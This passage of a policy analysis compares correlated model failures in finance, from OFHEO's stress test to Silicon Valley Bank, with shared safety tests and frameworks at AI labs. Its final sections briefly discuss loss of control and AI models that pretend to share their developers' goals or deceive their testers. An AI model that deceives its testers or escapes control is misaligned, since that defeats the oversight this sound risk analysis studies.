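The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO had taken it from house prices in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, which fell 11% from peak to trough. In the crisis, American house prices fell 18%. Worse, prices in the scenario rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to go bad. With the real fall in prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the companies failed.

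Even that version would not have shown the danger in 2005, because the test covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

OFHEO had reasons not to change its model. The law said that anyone with the right data must be able to apply the test, so OFHEO printed every equation and number in the official gazette, and a change would have required another public consultation. Its acting director told Congress that the model couldn't be a "black box", because the companies needed to use it to anticipate their capital requirements. Frame and colleagues think this turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave the companies less reason to invest in managing their own risks.

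Politics probably mattered at least as much. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO began investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget came with the condition that its director be replaced.

OFHEO's test is the best evidence for Michael Barr's prediction that publishing the Fed's models will make them slow to change. It shows what can happen when a weak regulator publishes a model and then finds it too much trouble to revise. But the Fed will consult the public every year, which gives it a regular chance to update its models, and it doesn't rely on Congress for its budget.

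This case is weaker evidence that a common model caused a common failure. The law confined both companies to the American mortgage market, so a national housing crash would have hurt both of them whatever models they used. Comparisons between the companies did not create this shared exposure. The test also never determined how much capital they had to hold, because a simpler legal minimum was higher throughout. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. The bad model therefore didn't let the companies hold less capital, but it did harm by giving nobody a reason to demand more.

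It is unclear how much an earlier warning would have helped. To meet a higher requirement in 2006 or 2007, the companies would have had to raise a lot of money quickly, charge more for guarantees or back fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues point out that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have worsened the crisis.

### Ratings built on the same history

Before 2008, a few rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, graded most American mortgage securities. Banks usually divided the payments from a pool of mortgages into slices. Investors in the safest slice were paid first, so they would lose money only if a large share of the mortgages defaulted.

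Suppose a pool contains $1 billion of mortgages, and the safest slice is worth $850 million because other investors bear the first $150 million of losses. In ordinary times, 5% of the loans default and half the money lent on them is lost, which comes to $25 million. If house prices fall nationwide, 40% of the loans default and the loss is $200 million, so the safest slice loses $50 million. A rater who thinks a nationwide fall is impossible will see no risk in this slice. A rater who thinks it has a 5% chance of happening will see a 5% chance of loss, which is much too high for a top grade.

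That one assumption affects every such security at once. Buying slices of a hundred different pools protects an investor well against trouble in one city, but not against a nationwide fall in prices.

The agencies badly underestimated this danger, but so did most of the market. Frame and colleagues note that no nationwide fall of this size had occurred since house-price indices were first compiled. Ten agencies with ten different statistical methods would probably all have thought it very unlikely if they had relied on the same few decades of American prices. To do better, an agency would have needed different evidence, such as data from housing crashes in other countries.

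The same applies to tests of AI models. Two labs can separately write tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons and still miss the same danger if both learned how such weapons are developed from the same few past attacks.

The agencies also had a financial incentive to be optimistic. The banks that created the securities chose who would rate them and paid for the rating, so an agency that insisted on a harsher scenario risked losing the business to a competitor. This was a kind of peer comparison, made by customers who preferred leniency. It is hard to say how much of the error came from this incentive and how much from an honest belief that prices would hold up.

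Supervisors made the consequences of the rating agencies' models worse by writing ratings into the capital rules. Under the rules Romano describes, a 1.6% fall in the value of highly rated mortgage securities was enough to use up the capital a bank had to hold against them. Banks also had less reason to do their own research, since a more cautious view of the securities would not have changed how much capital they had to hold.

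### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some hedge funds that choose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those that looked expensive, which was supposed to protect them from swings in the overall market. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, by Khandani and Lo, quotes Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily results followed the usual bell curve, even a loss of seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years, so the bell curve was a very bad description of the funds' risks.

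Khandani and Lo (2007) thought that one large fund or bank trading desk had probably been forced to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender wanted more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned. Other funds that owned many of the same shares then lost money and had to sell too. The first seller's trouble may have had nothing to do with shares.

The two economists couldn't see the funds' own positions, so they simulated funds that followed common strategies. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used five standard ways of choosing shares, such as buying companies that are cheap relative to the value in their accounts. They found signs of selling throughout July and then two sharp bursts. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the second ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m.

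Khandani and Lo also simulated a trader who buys what others are rushing to sell and resells it soon afterwards. In their simulation, this trader lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. They concluded that real traders of this kind had pulled back starting on 8 August, which left the funds with few buyers. All of this evidence is indirect, but the timing fits forced selling much better than it fits bad news about the companies, since there is no reason to expect such news to arrive in 45-minute bursts.

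Borrowing explains why the funds couldn't wait. In an invented example, a fund has $100 million of its own money. It owns $400 million of shares and has bet against another $400 million, and its lenders allow total positions of eight times its own money. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it bet against rise by 2%, the fund loses $16 million. It now has $84 million, which supports positions of $672 million, so it must close $128 million of them at once. A fund with positions of $100 million and no borrowing would have lost $2 million and could have kept all its positions.

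A fund could therefore have used a model that valued the shares correctly and still lost a lot of money, because it misjudged how many other funds held them. A risk model based on past prices can't measure how many funds hold the same shares now, and that number had probably grown since the period its data covered.

The funds' managers had read similar research and used similar data, and investors who compared returns may have led more funds to adopt whichever strategies were doing well. No supervisor had pushed them to be alike. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of similarity causing a joint loss, but the loss depended on each fund's sales hurting the others, which has no obvious counterpart among AI labs.

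### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who back them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of them at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The authorities closed the bank that day.

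Critics soon noticed that the Fed's stress tests had hardly ever covered a rapid rise in interest rates. Almost all the scenarios had been recessions in which short-term rates fell sharply, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). The American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022) pointed out that summer that mortgage rates peaked at 3.8% in the severe scenario for 2022. By the autumn, actual mortgage rates were around 7%. The Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, acknowledged a "natural human tendency to fight the last war" in a speech quoted in Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War*.

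So the tests had a blind spot that affected every bank that took them, but SVB hadn't taken them. Its first test would have been in 2024 because the rules gave growing banks a long transition period, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Fed identified four main causes: SVB's board and managers failed to manage its risks; supervisors didn't understand how vulnerable it was; they didn't make it fix the problems they found; and the Fed loosened its rules and became less assertive after Congress changed the law in 2018. The Fed did not list the content of the test scenarios as a main cause.

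An earlier stress test might not have helped SVB. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB would have taken its first one in 2020 if the rules had not been loosened. But interest rates fall in a typical scenario, which usually raises the value of long-term bonds, so the test would have made SVB's biggest risk look like a strength. The looser rules also ended a more promising requirement. SVB had to run its own stress test every year from 2014 to 2018, and under the old rules for larger banks it would have had to write scenarios based on its particular weaknesses. The Fed thought this might have helped SVB spot them.

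That supports variety, but only weakly, because SVB's own measures had already shown the problem. The bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

Supervisors had several warnings about SVB from comparing it with other banks. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve recounts that in June 2022 its staff listed the banks whose unrealised losses on bonds were largest relative to their capital, and that SVB was bigger than any bank ranked above it. But supervisors had grouped banks by size, so they left SVB out of that year's joint review of large banks' access to cash and out of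 a capital review that discussed such losses.

One common measure did mislead supervisors. Those overseeing medium-sized banks often looked at the share of a bank's funding that came from "core" deposits, which usually stay put. This worked for ordinary banks, but it made SVB, an unusual one, look fairly stable. The definition of core deposits excluded some kinds of money likely to leave quickly, but it included the very large uninsured accounts of technology companies.

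Paul Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that SVB's regular reports were enough for anyone to see that it was probably insolvent at market prices. CU Times reported that experts thought a better test scenario wouldn't have fixed SVB's internal problems. The case is therefore good evidence that a common test can leave out an obvious danger for years, but poor evidence that the omission caused the bank to fail.

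Regulators have since tried to consider a wider range of risks. In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023) argued for several exploratory scenarios alongside the main one. According to Banking Dive, the Fed's 2023 test already included an extra shock, with inflation and rising rates, for the trading books of the eight largest banks, though it didn't affect their capital requirements. The Federal Reserve also suggested reverse stress tests, in which supervisors assume that a bank has failed and work backwards to find what could have caused it. This method suits the search for shared blind spots because nobody has to think of the right scenario first. The same document cites an outside review from 2009 that criticised supervisors at the New York Fed for "a focus on relative rather than absolute assessments".

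### When banks choose their own models

If common models are dangerous, the natural alternative is for each bank to use its own, as banks in many countries did for their loans under the Basel II rules. Several economists have checked how honestly those banks reported the results.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans in Germany. German banks switched their loans to internal models in stages, so the economists could compare loans that went through the same recession under the old and new rules.

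In an earlier version of their paper, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' models underestimated the share of borrowers who would default by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the internal models also defaulted more often than loans made under the old system, although the banks had assigned them lower risk weights. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated the risk by more.

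*The limits of model-based regulation* also found that banks charged higher interest on these loans. That suggests the loan officers knew about the extra risk and wanted to be paid for it, even though the figures banks gave the regulator didn't include it. The omission is therefore less likely to have been an honest mistake by modellers who had only seen good years.

Under the Basel II formula for a typical company loan of €100 million, a bank that estimates a 2% annual chance of default needs about €9.2 million of capital. If it estimates 1%, it needs €7.4 million, so an error of one percentage point changes the requirement by about €1.8 million.

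Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the New York Fed compared American banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. The borrower's true riskiness can't explain differences between these estimates. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates, as one would expect if they were trying to make their capital look more adequate. Honest disagreement about a borrower wouldn't normally depend on how much capital a bank had.

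Using different models protects the financial system only if banks' errors at least partly cancel out. Ten banks with ten different models will still share a blind spot if each saves money by being too optimistic, and they will then run short of capital in the same recession. AI labs that design their own tests have a similar reason to be optimistic, because a worrying result can delay a release.

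This means that someone with enough power and information to reject self-serving models has to check the unusual ones. It doesn't show that a common model would have been better. A regulator's model can be wrong too, and if everyone uses it, there is no other model to compare it with.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Regulators responded with two simple rules that limit how much a bank can reduce its required capital by estimating its risks low. The leverage ratio ignores risk. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of the total of everything it has lent or invested and some other commitments. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, banks can still use their models, but the total of a bank's loans after risk weighting can't be less than 72.5% of what it would be under the standard risk weights. Countries have been phasing in the floor on different schedules.

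In a simplified example, a bank has lent €100 billion. The standard risk weights for its loans average 60%, but those from its own model average 30%.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | 8% × 60% × €100 billion | €4.8 billion |
| The bank's own model | 8% × 30% × €100 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × €100 billion | €3 billion |
| Output floor | 72.5% × €4.8 billion | €3.48 billion |

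The bank may use its own model but must meet the strictest of the last three requirements, so it needs €3.48 billion. If it adjusted its model to make its loans look safer, its requirement would not fall. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) reviews the research on internal models and favours simpler rules such as the leverage ratio.

The two rules affect variety differently. The leverage ratio doesn't require anyone to agree on which loans are risky, so it gives some protection even against risks that no model captures. The output floor is less neutral, because once a bank reaches it, the capital required for another loan depends on the standard risk weight instead of the bank's own estimate. The bank then has much the same incentives as one that uses the standard approach, including to buy assets whose risk the standard weights understate. It also has less reason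 to pay for a good model.

Neither rule helps much if regulators set it too low or measure capital badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already had a kind of leverage ratio, and it was stricter than their stress test. Even if its higher rate, 2.5%, had applied to all the mortgages they held or guaranteed, the minimum capital would have been about $130 billion, less than the $181 billion they lost on home loan guarantees alone between 2008 and 2010.

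The Fed estimated that SVB would have met a 3% leverage ratio. SVB's main capital ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2022, well above the minimum. Counting the unrealised losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell would have reduced this to 10.4%. Even that figure leaves out losses on the bonds it meant to keep until they matured, which accounting rules let it carry at cost, so a large part of the loss didn't show up in any capital ratio.

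### How much the shared models mattered

A different remedy would have helped in each case. The ratings rested on an assumption that was wrong from the start, so correcting them required someone with different evidence. OFHEO's model had fitted the loans of the 1980s and 1990s reasonably well but then went out of date, and updating it would have helped even if it had remained the only model. The quantitative funds needed to know how many others held the same shares, and better forecasts of company profits would not have helped them.

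OFHEO's mistake is probably the easiest one for someone comparing AI labs to repeat. Its errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006, so checking its predictions against results would have given little cause for alarm until the crash had begun. In 2005, the updated model began to predict a large rise in defaults. A fixed set of questions for AI models could also look reliable for some time and then fail when a new kind of model arrived, and AI models change much faster than mortgages.

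The table gives a judgement of what would have happened in each case if one thing had been different.

| Case | If firms had used more varied models | If firms had held more capital or borrowed less |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Probably trouble for both anyway, but perhaps an earlier warning | Similar losses, but a smaller rescue or none |
| Mortgage ratings | Fewer purchases of the securities, if some agencies had allowed for a nationwide crash | Losses for investors, but fewer failures of banks |
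| Quantitative funds | Smaller losses, if variety had led them to different shares | Much less forced selling |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Little difference, since managers explained away their own warnings | A better chance of surviving, though a run might still have started |

Thin capital and borrowed money seem to explain more of the damage than shared models do. Many investors made the same mistake about what internet companies were worth, and they lost trillions of dollars when technology shares crashed after 2000. But most had bought the shares with their own money, so they didn't have to sell to repay lenders, and few banks failed. Mortgage losses did far more harm to the financial system in 2008 because banks and the two mortgage companies had so little capital to absorb them.

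## When similar errors make disaster more or less likely

In both AI and finance, the harm from a shared error depends heavily on what happens after it. For AI labs, it depends mainly on whether one lab's error can cause a disaster on its own or several labs have to make the same one.

Economists have studied this distinction in things that protect a whole group. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes some that are only as good as the smallest contribution and others that are as good as the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) uses the example of a city's defences. If one wall surrounds the city, everyone's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, but if there are several walls, it depends only on the highest one.

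### Five labs and one danger

In an illustrative example, five labs test their new models for the same danger, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab misses the danger is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If their tests always agree, both chances are 0.1, because either all the labs miss the danger or none does.

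Real labs' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose that one time in five, a single random draw decides the result for all five labs, as if they had all relied on the same contractor's questions, and that the rest of the time their errors are independent.

at least one lab misses = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.35

all five labs miss = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001 = 0.02

The correlation between any two labs' errors is then 0.2. Two labs both miss the danger with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, which is 0.018 more than if their errors were independent. If their tests always agreed, the increase would be 0.09, five times as much.

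| Correlation | At least one lab misses | All five miss | Average number that miss | Average of that number squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If one lab's failure is enough to cause a disaster, similar errors make the disaster less likely. Each lab still misses the danger one time in ten, but the labs tend to miss it together, so there are more occasions when none of them misses it.

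If one lab's discovery is enough to warn all the others, a disaster happens only when all five labs miss the danger. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors then makes a disaster about 2,000 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent, and tests that always agree make it 10,000 times as likely.

If each failure adds the same amount of harm, correlation doesn't change the average harm, because the average number of failures stays at 0.5. But several failures at once may do extra harm, for instance by overwhelming the same hospitals or investigators. The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so five do 25 times as much harm as one. If the tests always agree, the average harm is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. If their errors are independent, it is the variance, 5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, plus the square of the average number of failures, 0.5² = 0.25,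 which makes 0.70. The middle row is a mix of the two, 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 1.06.

The figure of 0.00001 is very sensitive to small correlations. If a common draw decided the result one time in a hundred, the chance that all five labs miss the danger would be about 0.001. Labs that share researchers and suppliers are unlikely to be that independent. Models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A more realistic worry is that comparison raises an existing correlation, say from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance that all five miss the danger would then double from 0.02 to 0.04, while the chance that at least one misses it would fall from 0.35 to 0.29.

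The correlation between pairs of labs also doesn't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose that one danger in ten is hard to find and each lab misses it half the time, that each lab misses about 5.6% of the easier ones, and that the labs' errors are independent for any given danger. Each lab still misses 10% overall, and the correlation is again about 0.2, but the chance that all five miss a danger is 0.003 instead of 0.02. Anyone measuring how alike the labs are should therefore count the dangers that every lab missed, as well as comparing the labs two at a time.

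### Bringing up the weakest labs

In the example so far, all the labs are equally careful. Suppose instead that five labs miss the danger 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, with independent errors. A common standard could bring every lab's miss rate to 10% and raise the correlation between their errors to 0.2. Alternatively, the three weaker labs could adopt a common test with a 10% miss rate, while the two best labs keep their own tests.

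| Situation | At least one lab misses | All five miss | Average of the number squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any standard | 0.55 | 0.000015 | 1.05 |
| All labs follow the common standard | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| Only the three weaker labs adopt the common test | 0.19 | 0.00025 | 1.07 |

If one failure is enough for a disaster, the common standard is a clear improvement, mostly because the two weakest labs test better. If every lab had a 10% chance of a miss and there were no correlation, the chance of at least one miss would already have fallen from 0.55 to 0.41. But if one discovery protects everyone, the common standard makes things much worse. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the increase in joint failures almost cancels out the benefit of having fewer failures.

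Leaving the best labs alone does better than the common standard on the first two measures, partly because the example assumes that the three labs using the common test always get the same result. If their errors were independent, at least one of the five labs would miss the danger 34% of the time, about as often as under the common standard.

Varian's model suggests that labs may not reach even these results if each considers only its own costs and benefits. When everyone's safety depends on the smallest contribution, doing more than the least willing participant is wasted effort, so the whole group may settle at a low level. He shows that a legal standard of care can lead everyone to make the right effort if those who fall below it must pay for the harm. This supports a common minimum standard for AI labs, as long as the regulator knows how much care is enough.

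When only the largest contribution counts, one participant does all the work and the others rely on it. If four labs stopped looking for new dangers because they expected the fifth to warn them, the chance of missing a danger would be 10%, no matter how different the labs' methods had been.

### Two models of bank failure

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) analyses the trade-off in the earlier example of two banks, where mixing loans made each bank safer but a joint failure more likely. In Wagner's model, each bank can keep its own pool of loans or exchange part of it with the other bank. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives formulas for the case where the two pools are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum.

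Suppose the maximum is €100 million, and a bank fails if its assets are worth less than €20 million. With separate pools, each bank fails 20% of the time, both fail 4% of the time, and at least one fails 36% of the time. If the banks exchange half their loans, they hold identical assets and fail together whenever the two pools are worth less than €40 million in total.

A graph with one pool on each axis shows how often this happens. All possible outcomes fill a square with sides of 100. Both separate banks fail in a small square with sides of 20, which is 4% of the area. Both identical banks fail in a triangle with two sides of 40, which is 8%. The small square lies inside the triangle, so exchanging loans prevents none of the joint failures and adds new ones. If the pools are worth €5 million and €30 million, for example, only one separate bank fails, but two identical banks hold €17.5 million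 each and both fail.

Exchanging loans still lowers each bank's chance of failure from 20% to 8%. The disadvantage in Wagner's model is that a joint failure has an extra cost. A healthy bank can buy a failed bank's loans, but if both banks fail, the loans go to outsiders, who pay less because they know less about managing them. Wagner concludes that full diversification is then undesirable and that the best amount may be very low. In the example, however, exchanging half the loans does more harm than good only if a joint failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one.

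Cadenas and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on how one measures risk. The chance that the two banks' combined assets are worth less than €40 million is 8% whether or not they exchange loans. Value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, usually falls when they do. A regulator who used that measure might therefore lower the capital requirements of diversified banks, whereas Wagner's argument is a reason to raise them. Cadenas and colleagues are right about the measures, but combining the banks' assets assumes that one bank's gains can cover the other's losses, which doesn't normally happen between separate banks. The combined figure also leaves out the extra cost of having no healthy bank left to buy the loans.

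*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models many banks that spread their money over several assets. It calculates the cost to society by raising the number of bank failures to some power. If the power is one, each failure adds the same cost, and the mix of assets that is safest for each bank is also best for society. If the power is higher, as in the squared column above, it is better for society if the banks spread their money in different ways, even if that makes each bank a little less safe.

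This is the regulator's dilemma, and Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage "diverse diversification". How much this would help depends on the power, which is hard to measure. In the five-lab example, if the power is two, tests that always agree cause about 3.6 times as much harm as independent ones. If it is three, they cause almost 11 times as much.

Mixing assets makes each bank safer, but replacing its own test with another lab's helps a lab only if the other test is better. Labs can also keep their own tests and add a common one, which takes only extra time and staff.

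### How AI labs differ from banks

Forced sales spread losses between banks, and *A simulation of the insurance industry* mentions them as a concern for insurers too. AI labs have no counterpart to these sales, but they do have something like the missing buyer in Wagner's model. Hospitals and companies can switch to a competitor's model if one lab has to withdraw a dangerous one, but they have nothing safe to switch to if every leading model has the same flaw, so governments may be slower to order a withdrawal. This would make simultaneous failures more harmful than the same number of separate ones.

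There are also far fewer leading labs than banks. If each of the 43 banks in the European Banking Authority's latest comparison of trading risks had an independent 10% chance of making a serious error, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did, so the banking system has to be able to survive a single bank's failure. With five labs, there would be a 59% chance that none made such an error, which makes it more realistic to try to prevent every failure. That chance falls to 28% with twelve labs, the number that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Varian likewise found that systems that depend on their weakest participant become less reliable as more people take part.

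AI also changes faster than mortgages, so a shared test could go out of date sooner than the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. If labs reach a dangerous ability at different times, an incident at the first lab could warn the others. But they may have little time to react, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models that completed the simulated attack on a company network both came out in April 2026.

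Capital, deposit insurance and public money can absorb a bank's losses, and insurers or governments could pay for much of the damage from AI-assisted fraud. But no amount of money can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Preventing the first failure matters much more when the harm is irreversible. Wagner, like Beale and colleagues, worries mainly about several failures at once, so these results apply less well to the worst dangers from AI than to ordinary financial losses.

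Labs can also warn each other more safely than banks can. Silicon Valley Bank set off a run when it announced its losses, whereas a warning about a model does not normally make the model more dangerous. A warning that describes a weakness in detail can help attackers, but labs can share the details privately.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs tell each other about incidents and near misses. It also describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models. The exercise shows that labs with different methods can check each other's work, but any warning would have come after the models were released.

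Labs could help a lot by testing each other's models before release. Suppose the five labs each have a dangerous model and form a ring, in which each lab tests its own model and its neighbour's. Each lab's test either works on both models or fails on both. If each test has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one model gets past both of its testers is about 4.5%, compared with 41% if each lab tests only its own. If all the labs use the same test, the chance is 10% with or without the exchange.

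### How often a warning has to work

Whether similar tests help or harm therefore depends partly on how often one lab's warning protects the others. If a lab finds the danger, it has to tell the other labs, they have to believe it, and they have to act in time. Suppose that one lab's failure is enough for a disaster, and that all this happens with probability w:

chance of disaster = w × chance that all labs miss + (1 − w) × chance that at least one misses

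If warnings work half the time, the chance of disaster is 20% with independent tests and 10% with tests that always agree. If warnings work 90% of the time, the chance with independent tests falls to about 4%. It stays at 10% with tests that always agree, because no lab ever finds a problem that another missed. The risk is the same for both when warnings work about 76% of the time.

That percentage depends on the invented miss rates, so it isn't a target for real labs. But it shows that labs using different tests need a reliable way to pass on warnings, because a lab that finds a danger and tells nobody protects only its own users.

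Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, analyse a similar problem in which anyone in a group can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. They assume that all the members want what is best overall but sometimes misjudge it. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful project is good, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

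In one of their examples, p is about 16%, so with four members the chance is already about one half. The same could happen with a risky model that any of several labs could release, even if every lab had good intentions.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that members of a group share their evidence or defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote. Their slogan for deferring, "comply in action, defy in thought", would suit the labs well. If five labs run independent tests that each miss a danger 10% of the time, and all five follow the majority, they will all miss the danger only 0.9% of the time. If their tests always agreed, the vote would add no information and they would miss it 10% of the time. So labs can gain more from acting together when their evidence differs than when they make the same mistakes.

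Letting any one lab stop every release would catch even more dangers but also cause more false alarms. If each of five labs independently raised a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one would do so 23% of the time. Majority voting reduces both kinds of error, but four labs could outvote the only one with a good test.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that important advances have often come from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Galileo. The labs could allow for this by voting only on releases and leaving every lab free to publish an unpopular warning.

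### Misuse, theft and loss of control

A group that wants a biological weapon needs only one model that will help it, so a second lab's failure adds little to the risk. Criminals committing ordinary fraud can also try every lab's model, so the worst-protected one may account for most of the harm. Similar safeguards can therefore lower the overall risk of misuse, and strengthening the weakest lab's safeguards lowers it further.

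Attackers would also have more reason to get around a shared safeguard. But in the five-lab example, a shared safeguard that failed 10% of the time would have to start failing more than 41% of the time before separate safeguards were better. Differences between labs help more with discovering new kinds of misuse, because the lab that finds one can tell the others what to test for, as Lab E could have done in the invented example at the start.

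Model theft is also mostly a weakest-link problem. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk depends on the weakest security among the labs whose models are dangerous enough to be worth stealing. If all the labs used the same flawed software, a thief might be able to rob several, but the later thefts would probably add less harm than the first. It would still be useful for labs to watch for intruders in different ways, because if one lab notices a break-in and describes the method, the others can look for the same signs in their own systems.

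Loss of control is harder to classify. It means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can no longer stop it. One such system might be enough to cause a disaster. But if other labs' systems were still under control and could help contain it, losing control of several at once would be far worse than losing control of one. There is little evidence about which is more likely.

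Similarity between a single lab's own safeguards clearly makes disaster more likely, because one working safeguard may be enough to stop the system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 10%.

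Dung and Mai then ask which weaknesses seven AI safety methods share. They judge that three of the methods, all cheap and easy to add to current training, share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another trains it on an AI's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if checking an answer were no easier than producing it.

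Two other methods looked more complementary: having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical judgements rather than measured failure rates. They also knew of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

Their argument matters for comparing labs because a ranking could lead every lab to adopt the same few cheap methods. Suppose five labs each have two safeguards, each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a lab loses control only if both fail. If all the failures are independent, at least one lab loses control 4.9% of the time. If the failures of the two safeguards inside each lab have a correlation of 0.2, the figure rises to 13%, even though the labs' failures are still independent of each other.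 Someone grading the labs should therefore give more credit for a second safeguard that works differently from the first.

Similar training also makes one lab's discovery more useful to the others. If a lab catches its model deceiving its testers, labs that train their models similarly should suspect that theirs deceive testers too. But someone has to catch the deception first, so the more alike the models are, the more the labs gain from testing them in different ways.

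## How alike the labs' frameworks are, and what they all omit

More similarity could help or harm, depending partly on how alike the labs already are. This is easiest to check in their safety frameworks, which are public. By the end of 2025, most frameworks had the same main parts, but the labs had filled them in very differently. The labs had also left out some of the same things.

### Shared parts, different contents

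METR checked the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
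| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

METR also stressed that each framework "is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". Much of this variation doesn't show in the counts. A company counts under accountability whether it promises a yearly outside audit, as the Emirati company G42 does, or only mentions that it may consult outside experts, as Meta does. Nvidia and Cohere focus more than the others on the risks of particular uses, and Cohere's list includes discriminatory decisions and insecure code. xAI and Magic, a small developer of coding models, rely more on scores in standard tests.

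The labs' frameworks mostly address the same few dangers. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered chemical or biological weapons, and eleven covered cyberattacks or malware. Only half covered AI that automates AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's covered manipulation.

Some of the wording also matches. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a top level called "Critical", which a model can reach by helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". One company probably borrowed that phrase from the other, or both took it from somewhere else. But Microsoft also rates a model "Critical" if it makes known weapons much easier for people with little skill to build and use, while OpenAI would rate such a model only "High". A search for matching phrases would therefore overstate how similar these two thresholds are.

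The three leading labs have changed their documents since METR's count. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI added a second framework in May, mainly for regulators, and began rewriting its main one in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic would still belong among the labs with conditions for halting, but it now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

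### How far copying could take the labs

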